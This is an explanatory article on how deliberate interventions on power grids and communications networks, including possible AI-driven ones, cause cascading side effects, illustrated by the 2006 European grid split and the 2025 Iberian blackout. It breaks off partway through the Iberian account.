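# Unintended side effects of AI-driven actions on power grids, communications networks and industrial control systems

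## How an action on one line or link spreads

Power grids, communications networks and industrial plants rely on both human decisions and automatic control. Artificial intelligence (AI) helps run some of them, mostly by forecasting and advising staff. Researchers are also building AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. An agent connected to the controls could operate the equipment itself.

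An intervention is a deliberate change to a working system, such as opening a power line, cutting off some customers, altering a router's settings or changing a temperature target in a chemical plant. It is AI-driven when an AI system chooses it or carries it out. A side effect is a consequence that nobody intended or accounted for when choosing the intervention. Side effects can appear far from the original change, because other parts of the system have to carry the load that one part drops. If those parts then fail and shift their own load onward, engineers call the sequence a cascading failure.

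Most documented cascades began with people, weather, broken equipment or conventional automation, without AI involvement. They are still useful evidence because a line that opens has the same effect on neighbouring lines whatever caused it to open.

### How much an AI system may do on its own

An AI system in a control room with an overloaded power line could have one of four levels of authority. If it can only advise, it alerts the operator to the overload and may suggest a remedy, but the operator decides what to do and enters any command by hand. If it can propose actions, it drafts the exact command, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. If it can act within fixed limits, it sends commands itself, but only commands of listed kinds and sizes. For example, it might be able to change a battery's output by up to 50 megawatts (MW) but have no access to circuit breakers. If it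 can act freely, it can send any command the control software will accept.

In practice, these degrees of authority are hard to separate. An operator who has ninety seconds and approves whatever appears on the screen provides no real check. A forecast that another program uses to adjust power stations is part of the control process, even if it is presented as advice. It makes more sense to judge an AI system's authority by how its output reaches the equipment, and by who could stop a mistake on the way, than by the product's label.

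Fixed limits restrict the size of an intervention but do not directly limit the size of its side effects. A fifty-megawatt intervention that is trivial on a lightly loaded grid may be too much for a line that is already full.

### Balance, frequency and voltage

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so at every moment generators must produce what customers are using plus what the wires lose as heat.

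Large generators on the same grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation and they slow down; they speed up when supply exceeds demand. Frequency therefore shows whether the whole connected grid is in balance, and in normal operation it is practically the same in Portugal as in Poland.

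How fast frequency moves matters as much as how far. In the first moments after a power station fails, before any reserve responds, frequency falls at a rate of

f × ΔP / (2H)

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall as a fraction of the running generators' capacity, and H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that capacity. With f at 50 Hz, H at 5 seconds and a shortfall of 2 percent, the rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10, or 0.1 Hz a second. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and add no spinning mass, so a grid that relies on them heavily tends to have a smaller H. Halve H and the same loss pulls frequency down twice as fast. Fast reserves, batteries among them, can make up for some of this. If they fall short and frequency reaches a preset floor (49 Hz in continental Europe), automatic devices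 begin load shedding: they cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid in balance.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment and sustains the electric and magnetic fields they need, without delivering net energy. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so equipment near a voltage problem has to supply or absorb it. A heavily loaded line consumes reactive power and lowers the voltage, while a long, lightly loaded line produces it and raises the voltage. Switching a line to relieve an overload can therefore push the voltage at a nearby substation out of range while frequency barely changes. An automated controller that monitors only frequency and line loading would not detect this.

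No one can simply send power along a chosen line, because current divides among all the available paths at once, in inverse proportion to how strongly each path opposes it (its impedance). A contract between a wind farm in the north and a city in the south sets who pays whom, but not which route the power takes. Operators can steer part of the flow with a few devices, such as phase-shifting transformers and direct-current links, but the flow on most lines depends on everything else connected to the grid. Disconnecting one line therefore changes the flow on all its neighbours, including lines that belong to another company or country.

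### Relays and the N-1 rule

A protective relay automatically disconnects equipment when current, voltage or frequency passes a set limit. This disconnection is called a trip. Relays typically act within a fraction of a second, mostly on local measurements, to keep a fault from burning out a transformer or killing someone under a fallen wire. They trip regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid.

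Relays can also trip healthy equipment. A distance relay, a common type on high-voltage lines, divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current. A short circuit makes this ratio low, and the relay trips the line. A very heavy load combined with sagging voltage also lowers the ratio on a healthy line, and if it falls far enough, the relay trips that line when its capacity is most needed.

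Because this happens faster than people can respond, operators have to build in the defence beforehand. The N-1 rule requires that a grid stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, such as a line, a generator or a transformer. If one fault makes the relays disconnect several components together, planners count the group as one loss. But when an operator deliberately takes a line out for maintenance, the rule has to hold again for the grid without that line.

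### Three lines that carry 2,100 MW

Suppose three identical lines connect a region with spare power stations to a region that needs their output. Each line is rated at 1,000 MW. Together they carry 2,100 MW, so each carries 700 MW, or 70 percent of its rating, which seems safe.

Now somebody opens one line, perhaps because a sensor on it gives an odd reading. Customers are still using 2,100 MW and power stations are still producing it, so the two remaining lines carry 1,050 MW each, 5 percent above their rating. If a relay trips one of them, the last line must carry all 2,100 MW, more than twice its rating, and it will trip too.

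The highest transfer that satisfies the N-1 rule is 2,000 MW, because losing any one of the three lines leaves two, each rated at 1,000 MW. In general, n equal lines, each with a rating of R, have an N-1 limit of (n − 1) × R. At 2,100 MW, the grid in the example was already breaking the rule before anyone acted on it, although every line was well below its own rating.

| Transfer (MW) | Each of three lines | Each of two, after one opens | The last line, if another trips |
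|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 700 | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| 2,000 | 667 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,900 | 633 | 950 | 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the 1,900 MW row, opening a line looks safe but leaves the grid exposed to the next fault. An AI system that checks only for immediate overloads would approve the action, since each remaining line would carry 950 MW. The region would then depend on two lines whose N-1 limit is 1,000 MW. If lightning then trips one of them, the other has to carry all 1,900 MW. To open the line safely, the transfer must first be reduced to 1,000 MW. To catch this problem, the system has to check whether the grid would still meet the N-1 rule after the action, which is a separate calculation from checking for immediate overloads.

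The N-1 limit is lower when the lines have different impedances, so it has to be calculated from the flows, not from spare capacity alone. Suppose the third line has the same 1,000 MW rating but twice the impedance of the others because it takes a longer route. The flow then divides 40, 40 and 20 percent. If one of the two shorter lines trips, the other carries two thirds of the total and the long line one third. Two thirds of the transfer must stay within 1,000 MW, so the N-1 limit drops to 1,500 MW, even though the ratings still add up to 3,000 MW. At that limit, after the loss, the long line carries only 500 MW, and the grid cannot use the rest of its capacity without overloading the remaining short line.

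Power lines can briefly carry more than their rated load. A rating mostly reflects how hot the wire may become, and wires take minutes to heat, so operators who find two lines at 105 percent of their ratings usually have time to turn down power stations on one side and turn up others on the other. Whether a blackout follows may depend on how well they use those minutes. Hot wires also sag, however, and a line that sags into a tree trips at once.

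If the last of the three lines trips and no other path exists, the grid splits. The sending region has 2,100 MW too much, so its frequency rises and power stations there disconnect to avoid damage. The receiving region has 2,100 MW too little. If its running generators have a capacity of 20,000 MW, the shortfall is 10.5 percent, and with H at 5 seconds, frequency falls by about 0.5 Hz a second. Without reserves, it would fall from 50 Hz to the 49 Hz floor in roughly two seconds. Operators can't intervene that quickly, and neither can an AI agent that needs several seconds to produce a plan, so customers depend on protection that is already in place.

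### The control room's picture

Control room operators monitor the grid indirectly, through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that reads remote equipment and sends it commands. Readings typically arrive every few seconds from thousands of points. Some are late or missing, and a few are wrong.

Software combines meter readings with a model of the network to calculate a picture of the grid called a state estimate. In the standard method, the program searches for the set of voltages and phase angles that best fits all the measurements together. It minimises the sum of (z − h(x))² / σ² over all measurements, where z is a measurement, h(x) is the value the model predicts for it if the grid is in state x, and σ is the meter's usual error. If a single meter's reading is inconsistent with all those around it, the difference between z and h(x) is large, and the program can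 exclude that reading.

The method is much weaker when the model is wrong. If the model shows a line in service that is actually open, correct measurements look like errors, and the program may discard them or fail to find a solution. Either failure also affects a second program, which uses the state estimate to calculate the flows after each loss on a list of possible losses. This program warns operators when losing a line would overload a transformer, for example, and by what percentage. The control room uses these results to check whether it meets the N-1 rule. Each run takes minutes, so the results describe the grid as it was a short time earlier, and they cover only the losses on the list.

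The standard example is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, though no AI was involved. An analyst at the Midwest's regional grid operator had turned off the state estimator's automatic runs to correct an error and forgot to turn them back on. Separately, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had stopped working without its operators noticing. As lines tripped, the operators there kept making reasonable decisions based on outdated information about the grid.

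An AI agent would have the same problem. It chooses its interventions from the state estimate, and if its makers first test an intervention on a digital twin (a computer model of a real system, used to predict the result of an action), the twin generally starts from the same estimate, so one error can affect both the choice and the test. An experienced operator may doubt the screen when a phone call from a substation contradicts it. An agent can do so only if its makers have given it a second source of information and a way to weigh it against the estimate.

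### The same pattern in a communications network

Problems also spread through communications networks, but by a different mechanism. Routers pass data onward according to a table of routes. When a router loses a link, it removes the routes that used the link and sends the change to neighbouring routers, which recalculate their own tables and send updates to their neighbours. Traffic then moves to the remaining links. Unlike grid operators, network operators choose the paths, through the rules they set in the routers. An overloaded link drops the excess traffic but does not disconnect itself.

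The overload grows because devices resend dropped messages. Suppose that after one link is lost, the remaining two can deliver 2,000 messages a second while users are sending 2,100. In the first second, 100 messages fail. Devices resend them, so 2,200 arrive in the next second and 200 fail. Ten seconds after the start, the load has reached 3,100 a second, although users are still sending only 2,100 new messages a second. Real overloads can be worse because equipment also uses capacity on attempts that fail, so it delivers fewer messages as the load grows. The overload can then continue after the fault that caused it has been fixed.

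Network engineers have built in safeguards against overload. Internet connections commonly send data more slowly when some of it is lost, and well-designed programs wait longer after each failed attempt, with some randomness so that they don't all retry at once. These safeguards handle everyday congestion, but they help less when a million phones lose contact at the same moment and all try to register again, because registration usually depends on a few central machines sized for ordinary days.

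Routers also have a mechanism similar to a relay. Neighbouring routers exchange short messages at regular intervals to confirm that they are working. A router swamped with route changes may be too busy to answer in time, so its neighbours treat it as failed and withdraw the routes through it. This creates more route changes for the other routers. The automatic response removes working equipment when its loss does the most harm, as a distance relay does when it trips a sound line under heavy load.

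Power grids and communications networks depend on each other. Base stations and exchanges need electricity, and grid control rooms need data links to monitor their substations. In the Italian blackout of 2003, the loss of power disabled part of the telecommunications network, which hampered the people managing the grid.

### What AI does in control rooms in late 2026

In November 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability rules for grids in the United States and Canada, published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. The paper described AI mainly as support for human operators, who kept the authority to act. Much of what operators have published since fits that description.

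The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90 percent of the state's electric load, had two machine-learning forecasting tools in use by August 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large customers who can raise or lower their use at will. Both forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. Each forecast averages the results of seven models, with a further model for some kinds of extreme weather. Staff use the tools to analyse problems in the market.

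A third tool, which was still in development, looks for wrong prices in the real-time market. ERCOT traced most of these errors to bad input data in the program that decides how much each power station should produce. The existing check relied on fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. This is a concern for AI-driven control because the bad data were entering a conventional program that was already making these decisions automatically.

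The same paper discusses advice from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only as a possibility. The models would read SCADA data and recommend load shedding in an emergency. ERCOT advises caution because the models have little training data from the field, lack safety guardrails and a grounding in physical principles, and produce probabilistic output. It adds that much of its own operating data is incomplete or inconsistent.

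The 2026 evidence suggests that AI use has widened but remains much the same in kind. In October, Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, named demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs as the applications, and said that uneven or unauditable output was holding back others. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. In December, Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reported that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were working together on machine learning for interconnection planning, which studies how new power stations and large customers may connect, well before anything is switched. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes items on a forecasting partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, and a New York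 audit of utilities' AI use that cites risk in a "growing dependency".

AI is moving rapidly from pilot projects to real deployment, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), the research body of the US power industry. EPRI made this claim when announcing SAFERai.power, a project to help utilities judge whether an AI system is ready for use. It has reason to stress urgency when promoting a new initiative, and its press release gives no count of deployments. The project's common framework, which is to cover failure modes, guardrails and levels of autonomy, is still only planned. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC and two of the largest US grid operators, PJM and MISO, among the founding members. That such major organisations were only starting on a shared framework in August 2026 suggests they did not already have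 one that satisfied them.

Grids have used closed-loop control without AI for decades. In closed-loop control, a system measures, decides and acts without waiting for a person. Automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds by fixed formulas, and a remedial action scheme automatically takes one fixed, pre-approved action when defined conditions occur. Software with more freedom already runs some equipment at the grid's edge. For example, Tesla's Autobidder bids batteries into electricity markets and dispatches them, including the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia. It works within the battery's physical limits and the market's rules, and it does not switch transmission lines.

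In 2016 Google had an AI system that recommended settings for the cooling plant in its data centres, and in 2018 its subsidiary DeepMind reported that the system was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes the AI chose actions that it predicted would save energy within a set of safety constraints. The local control system checked the actions before carrying them out, and staff could take back control at any time. This is easier to do in a cooling plant than on a grid, because the plant has one owner and cooling water warms up slowly.

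The Genesis Mission, a federal programme set up in November 2025 to apply AI to science, shows the direction of US research. The Department of Energy selected its first 278 projects on 22 July 2026, with $293 million of research funding available, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. By October the first-year total had reached 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

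Several of the projects concern grids. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes tools to manage grid operations, speed up interconnection studies and support operators in real time. One award went to an EPRI project called Scalable Agentic Grid Engine, a name that suggests the work involves agents. A more typical project, led by Arizona State University, is to build a planning tool that assesses thousands of scenarios of demand, new technology and extreme weather, as T&D World's *DOE Selects ASU to Lead Genesis Mission Project for Grid Resilience Initiative* reports. GridFM 2.0, backed by the department's Office of Electricity, has already reached the programme's second phase, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

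None of these awards is evidence of a deployment. According to the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, 2026), which received 12 of them, the first-phase money pays teams to design and demonstrate research workflows and find out whether they help. Where the programme mentions closed loops or automated operation, the equipment tends to belong to a laboratory. MeriTalk's list includes an autonomous system at Los Alamos for qualifying nuclear fuel, and ExecutiveGov mentions an automated assistant from Northeastern University that will help tune a machine for separating rare isotopes. A bad setting on such equipment can waste an experiment but will not cause a city-wide blackout.

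Mobile networks have used closed loops for longer. The standards body 3GPP has specified self-organising functions since 2008, starting with one that lets base stations update their own lists of neighbouring cells. Later functions move users from crowded cells to quiet ones, or switch off spare cells at night to save energy. Much of this is rule-based automation, though equipment makers have been adding learned models. TM Forum, an industry association, grades network autonomy from level 0, fully manual, to level 5, fully autonomous. Several large operators have announced level 4 as a goal, but operators reach that level for particular tasks long before they reach it for a whole network.

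These functions also produce small-scale side effects. Switching off a cell shifts its users to neighbouring cells, much as opening a line shifts its power to neighbouring lines. If the load-balancing function is moving users into a cell that the energy-saving function is about to switch off, callers lose their connections even though each function is working correctly by its own measure. The standards therefore provide for coordination, so that one function can be held back while another finishes its change.

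## The European grid split of 4 November 2006

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass under it. Half an hour later, its staff joined two conductors in a substation to relieve another line that was too heavily loaded. The load on that line rose instead, a relay tripped it, and within 20 seconds the grid of continental Europe had split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power. People made every decision up to the first trip and conventional relays disconnected the lines, so no AI was involved.

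The fullest account is *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the final report by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators. The investigators came from UCTE's member companies and relied on data from those companies without auditing it. ERGEG, the group of European energy regulators, did its own analysis and also traced the disturbance to northern Germany.

### The ship and the earlier hour

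The double-circuit, 380-kilovolt (kV) line ran between the Conneforde and Diele substations. On 18 September the Meyerwerft shipyard asked E.ON Netz to switch it off at 01:00 on 5 November so that the *Norwegian Pearl* could travel to the North Sea. E.ON Netz had done this several times before. It found no violation of the N-1 rule and told the neighbouring operators, RWE in western Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands. Their own checks showed a heavily loaded but secure grid. The companies also reduced the capacity available for power trades from Germany to the Netherlands during those hours by a total of 509 MW.

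At about noon on 3 November the shipyard asked for the switching to happen three hours earlier, at 22:00 on 4 November, and E.ON Netz provisionally agreed. The reduction in trade could not also be brought forward, because under the auction rules the capacity for 4 November had been fixed at 08:00 on 3 November. The forecast file that E.ON Netz sent to other European operators that evening still showed the line in service. RWE and TenneT learned of the new time at 19:00 on 4 November.

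UCTE's report gives conflicting accounts of what E.ON Netz checked on 3 November. One chapter describes a new analysis that found no violation of the N-1 rule, and another describes only an estimate from experience. The accounts of the evening of 4 November are consistent. At 21:29 E.ON Netz calculated the flows and found nothing over its limit. It did not run an N-1 check for the grid without the Ems line, although its own rules required one. The staff assumed from experience that the grid would pass.

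The grid would have failed a check of whether it could safely lose any single line. In UCTE's later simulation of the grid just after the switching, losing either the Bechterdissen–Elsen or the Elsen–Twistetal line overloaded the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line, which linked E.ON Netz to RWE, by enough to trip it at once.

RWE ran an N-1 check at 21:30, and its grid passed. But the check left out failures inside E.ON's network, because no European rule specified how much of a neighbouring grid a check had to cover.

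### One line, two sets of limits

E.ON Netz opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. The flow on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line jumped by more than 600 MW, to over 1,200 MW. The company at each end of the line had set its own current limits, in amperes (A), so how serious the increase was depended on which company's limits were used.

| Limit on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line | E.ON Netz end | RWE end |
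|---|---|---|
| Thermal capacity | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Warning | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Relay trips the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

By E.ON Netz's figures, a current of 2,200 A left time to arrange a remedy, but by RWE's the line would already have tripped. E.ON Netz said that its dispatchers, the staff who operate the grid, did not know the settings at Wehrendorf. RWE said it had supplied them, most recently in September 2003. RWE also phoned at 21:41 to give its warning value, and described the relay settings in another call between 21:46 and 21:52. E.ON Netz's dispatchers did not use the correct settings, although the company had been told them nearly 20 minutes before the line tripped.

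The dispatchers could also use redispatch, a dependable remedy that means raising the output of some power stations and lowering that of others. E.ON Netz had used it before in similar situations, once during an earlier ship passage. But redispatch cost money and took at least 15 minutes to arrange. Switching was free, and German law and company procedure required dispatchers to try it first. Until 22:07, E.ON Netz saw no immediate need for redispatch.

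Between 22:02 and 22:10 the flow on the line rose by about 130 MW. Such a rise was ordinary because trades and power station schedules change on the hour. UCTE attributed about 70 MW to a shift in exchanges between Germany and the Netherlands and about 30 MW to three power stations. By 22:07 the current had passed RWE's warning value, and it was too late for redispatch.

### The correction at Landesbergen

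A busbar is a heavy conductor that connects several lines inside a substation. The Landesbergen substation had two. When a particular power plant was running, E.ON Netz normally kept them separate to limit the current of any short circuit. That plant was off on 4 November.

At 22:08 RWE phoned again and asked for urgent action. The dispatchers at E.ON Netz estimated, without a calculation, that coupling the two busbars would lower the current on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line by about 80 A. They coupled the busbars at 22:10:11 without consulting RWE. In UCTE's simulation, the same action raised the current by 67 A and the flow from 1,225 to 1,274 MW. Two seconds after the coupling, the relay at Wehrendorf tripped the line at 2,120 A.

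UCTE did not count the coupling as a cause because the grid was already insecure and a small rise in flow could have started the cascade anyway. That seems right about the danger, but it may understate the coupling's effect. In the simulation, the coupling raised the current by 67 A, more than three times the 20 A by which the current exceeded the relay's setting, so without the coupling the line might have stayed in service for at least a little longer. The comparison is rough because the simulation used a snapshot of the grid from 22:00.

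E.ON blamed errors of human judgement and ruled out technical failure, as Agence Europe (2006) reported in *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November*. This explanation leaves out that E.ON Netz had no control-room software to repeat the N-1 check automatically, while most European operators repeated the check at regular intervals.

### From one line to three grids

Power from the lost line shifted to neighbouring lines. A 220 kV line tripped at 22:10:15 and the Bechterdissen–Elsen line at 22:10:19, and the overloads then spread south through E.ON's grid. By 22:10:27, 14 circuits had tripped in 14 seconds.

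At that point the generators on either side of the gap could no longer turn in step. Voltage collapsed on the lines still joining them, and distance relays in Austria, Croatia and Hungary opened those lines almost at once. The split was complete just before 22:10:29.

| Area | Main countries | Generation before the split | Imbalance | Furthest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | Spain, France, Italy, western Germany | 182,700 MW | 8,940 MW short | about 49 Hz |
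| North-east | North-eastern Germany, Poland, Czech Republic | 62,300 MW | over 10,000 MW surplus | about 51.4 Hz |
| South-east | Greece, Romania, Bulgaria, Serbia | 29,100 MW | about 770 MW short | about 49.8 Hz |

In the west, frequency fell to about 49 Hz in roughly ten seconds. The fastest reserves there could supply only about 2,050 MW, less than a quarter of the shortfall, so automatic load shedding made up most of the difference. The western operators cut off about 17,000 MW of customer demand, nearly all of it automatically, and 1,600 MW of pumps at storage plants. CRE's *Rapport d'enquête de la Commission de régulation de l'énergie sur la panne* (2007), the French regulator's inquiry, reports that 5 million of the roughly 15 million affected customers were in France.

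The demand cut off was almost twice the original shortfall because 10,900 MW of generation also tripped in the west. Much of it came from wind turbines and small heat-and-power plants, which typically had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. Losing one small plant would hardly matter, but thousands of megawatts disconnected when the grid was already short of power. The effects reached North Africa, where the link between Spain and Morocco tripped on low frequency and the Moroccan grid shed at least 300 MW. The resulting swing in power flows led another automatic scheme to cut off 31 MW of customers in Tunisia.

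In the north-east, about 6,200 MW of wind power tripped, which helped at first by bringing the frequency down to about 50.3 Hz. A few minutes later the turbines began to reconnect automatically, and the grid operators could not stop them. Polish and Czech power stations reduced their output to compensate. This increased the flow eastward out of Germany, and some lines there reached 120 to 140 percent of their limits. UCTE saw a real danger of another split. Operators relieved the worst overloads by turning generation up or down and starting pumps.

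Seven attempts to reconnect the areas failed between 22:34 and 22:47, several of them with a frequency difference of about 0.3 Hz between the two sides. The eighth, on a shorter line and with a difference of 0.18 Hz, succeeded at 22:47, and the south-east was reconnected two minutes later. According to UCTE, the grid was fully resynchronised 38 minutes after the split, and every country was back to normal in less than two hours.

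Several protections kept this from becoming a continental blackout. The relays separated the three areas before the generators could damage themselves by pulling against one another. Load shedding stopped the fall in frequency in the west, where operators then started 16,800 MW of reserve generation by hand. The shortfall in the south-east was too small to require disconnecting any customers. The automatic devices responded to local measurements and did not depend on information about events in Germany, which was important because most of the operators learned only the next day that the grid had split into three.

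### Why a sensible correction can have the wrong sign

A small network, much simpler than Landesbergen, shows why joining a nearly full line to one with spare capacity can fail to relieve it.

Suppose two separate busbars each feed one line to the same city. Both lines are rated at 1,000 MW, but the long line has twice the impedance of the short one. The short line carries 980 MW and the long line 600 MW, so the long line appears to have 400 MW to spare. When an operator couples the busbars, the combined 1,580 MW divides between the lines in inverse proportion to their impedance, so the short line takes two thirds. Its load rises to 1,053 MW, which overloads it, while the long line's load falls to 527 MW.

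If the long line had been carrying only 400 MW, the same action would have worked.

| Short line before (MW) | Long line before (MW) | Short line after coupling (MW) | Change (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 400 | 920 | −60 |
| 980 | 490 | 980 | 0 |
| 980 | 600 | 1,053 | +73 |

Coupling relieves the short line only if the short line's flow multiplied by its impedance is larger than the same product for the long line. In the last row the products are 980 × 1 = 980 for the short line and 600 × 2 = 1,200 for the long line, so power crosses the coupling towards the short line, which is already nearly full. A display of line loadings in percent does not show this. An operator who has seen the coupling work one evening could repeat it on another, with the short line at the same loading, and get the opposite result because of a change on the long line. A real grid has many more paths, and only a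 calculation of the flows can reliably show whether coupling will relieve a line or load it further.

The coupling in this example is a case of Braess's paradox, in which adding a connection to a network makes it perform worse. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the paradox in 1968 for road traffic, where a new road can lengthen everyone's journey.

### Braess's paradox in the laboratory and in the German grid

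Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues produced the effect in a laboratory grid (*Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids*, 2022). They connected two generators and two motors in a ring of four lines, then strengthened one line by lowering its reactance (the part of impedance that matters most on high-voltage lines) from 0.25 to 0.01 ohms. The current fell on the line next to it but rose on the most heavily loaded line, which was farther away. The measurements matched standard power-flow calculations. The researchers did not load the line until it failed, because this would have destroyed the equipment, so the experiment shows how the load moves but does not reproduce the blackout that might follow.

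They explain that a strengthened line carries more power while generation and consumption stay the same, so the extra flow has to circulate around a loop. This flow adds to the load on lines that already carry power in the same direction around the loop and subtracts from the load on the others. In the two-line example, 73 MW circulates through the coupling and out along the short line, then returns against the existing flow on the long one.

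Schäfer and colleagues turned this into a rule of thumb, which predicts harm if the extra flow runs in the same direction as the busiest line's flow around the shortest loop containing both that line and the strengthened one. In simulations, the rule identified about 88 percent of the harmful upgrades on two kinds of artificial network, and about 72 percent on a standard test grid and on randomly generated power grids. Between 3 and 11 percent of its predictions were wrong, and in the remaining cases it gave no answer. The tests assumed identical lines and very small changes. The rule may help a person see why an action is suspect, but it is too unreliable to justify approving one.

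The researchers also simulated Germany's planned grid extensions in a very windy hour. Reinforcing some lines near Gütersloh, in the grid of Amprion (the successor to RWE's grid company), increased the flow along the whole corridor from Landesbergen to the Ruhr. Most of the corridor's unreinforced lines belonged to TenneT, which had since taken over E.ON's grid, and no upgrade was planned for them. An upgrade by one company could therefore still overload its neighbour's lines in the same area sixteen years after the split.

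Schäfer and colleagues then doubled the capacity of each line in the model, one at a time. Most changes had little effect on the other lines, but the effects that did occur were almost as likely to be harmful as helpful, so an operator relying on general intuition would be close to guessing. The result concerns permanent upgrades rather than emergency switching, and outsiders can't rerun the model because its grid data are confidential. They cite the Landesbergen coupling as a real case where an added connection played a crucial role, though they did not simulate it.

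### What an automatic system would have needed to know

An automatic system controlling E.ON's switches that evening would probably have rejected the coupling if it had run an ordinary power-flow calculation on an accurate model. It could still have failed in other ways.

First, an automatic system would have needed RWE's relay setting for the line, which was lower than E.ON's. With only E.ON's setting, it would have calculated a trip at 3,000 A and probably not treated 2,050 A as urgent. RWE said it had exchanged data containing the correct figure years earlier, and it repeated the figure by phone that evening. The system would also have needed a way for a person to correct the value after such a call.

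It also needed the current topology, meaning which lines and busbars were connected. Construction work had split the Borken substation in two, which closed off one east–west route, and several lines in the region were out for maintenance. TenneT had changed the settings of a phase-shifting transformer at 19:33. A digital twin loaded with the previous day's forecast file would have shown the Ems line in service. The original approval was out of date in the same way, because it applied to a particular hour and the reduced trade planned for it. When the hour changed, the approval should have lapsed until someone repeated the calculation.

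A system that counted only overloads inside E.ON's grid could also have missed the effect on lines outside it. UCTE recommended that N-1 checks include failures in neighbouring grids, that they run regularly and feed the control room's alarms, and that operators simulate corrective actions before relying on them. UCTE wrote these recommendations for human operators, but software would need the same checks.

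The last requirement is timing. RWE gave its first warning at 21:41, and the flow began its final rise at 22:02. Redispatch needed at least 15 minutes, so there was time for it if someone started early. An AI agent told to try no-cost switching first, and to act only when a line passed its limit, could have waited as long as the dispatchers did. It would have to allow for those 15 minutes and start redispatch while the line was still within its rating.

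## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed just after 12:33 on 28 April 2025, less than 90 seconds after voltages began rising rapidly. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, and more than 50 million people lost power. In the half hour before, operators had fixed a different problem, but their corrections had raised the voltage. The actions that contributed to the collapse came from people, market schedules and conventional automation, and the investigators attributed none of them to AI.

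ENTSO-E, which replaced UCTE as the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the conclusions, describes the Iberian blackout as the first in Europe to result from overvoltage. Earlier blackouts, including the 2006 split, had spread mainly through overloaded lines.

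### How Spain controlled its voltage

Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (Mvar). *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a power line produces and absorbs reactive power at the same time. Production depends on the square of the line's voltage, which normally stays almost constant, while absorption depends on the square of the current, which changes throughout the day.

Suppose a line produces 60 Mvar at any load and absorbs 60 Mvar when it carries 600 MW. At 900 MW it absorbs 135 Mvar, so it draws a net 75 Mvar from the grid. If the flow drops to 300 MW, the line absorbs only 15 Mvar and supplies the other 45 Mvar. The area now has 120 Mvar more than before, and its voltage rises unless other equipment absorbs the difference.

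Conventional power stations are the main equipment for this, because their generators can absorb or supply reactive power continuously as the voltage changes. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had scheduled ten of them to do this on 28 April, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025). One of the two in the south-west broke down the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Red Eléctrica's security checks the next morning found no need to replace it for the rest of the day. The loss mattered because much of Spain's solar generation was in the south-west, where distant power stations could do little to control the voltage.

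Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power whenever they are connected. In Spain, staff switched these by hand.

Wind and solar plants connect through electronic inverters, which can regulate voltage. Portugal required many of these plants to do so. Spain instead required a fixed power factor, so a plant absorbed reactive power in proportion to its output. A solar farm that absorbed 20 Mvar at 100 MW would absorb only 10 Mvar at 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high.

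Spain's 400 kV grid was allowed to operate at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Power stations could therefore begin to disconnect at a voltage the control room still considered acceptable.

### The oscillations and the measures against them

For nearly five minutes from 12:03, power and voltage in Iberia swung up and down about once every 1.6 seconds. At two substations in Extremadura, the voltage varied by more than 30 kV between the top and bottom of a swing, and at one of them it briefly fell below 375 kV. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, traced the swings to a solar plant in Badajoz that was producing about 250 MW, and suspected a fault in its controls (*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025*, 2025). The panel also blamed inverter-based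 equipment in southern Spain.

A second, slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22. In this familiar European pattern, generators in Iberia swing against those in the east of the continent about once every five seconds. If such swings grow, they can pull parts of a grid out of step, so Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart, RTE, had agreed on a procedure for damping them.

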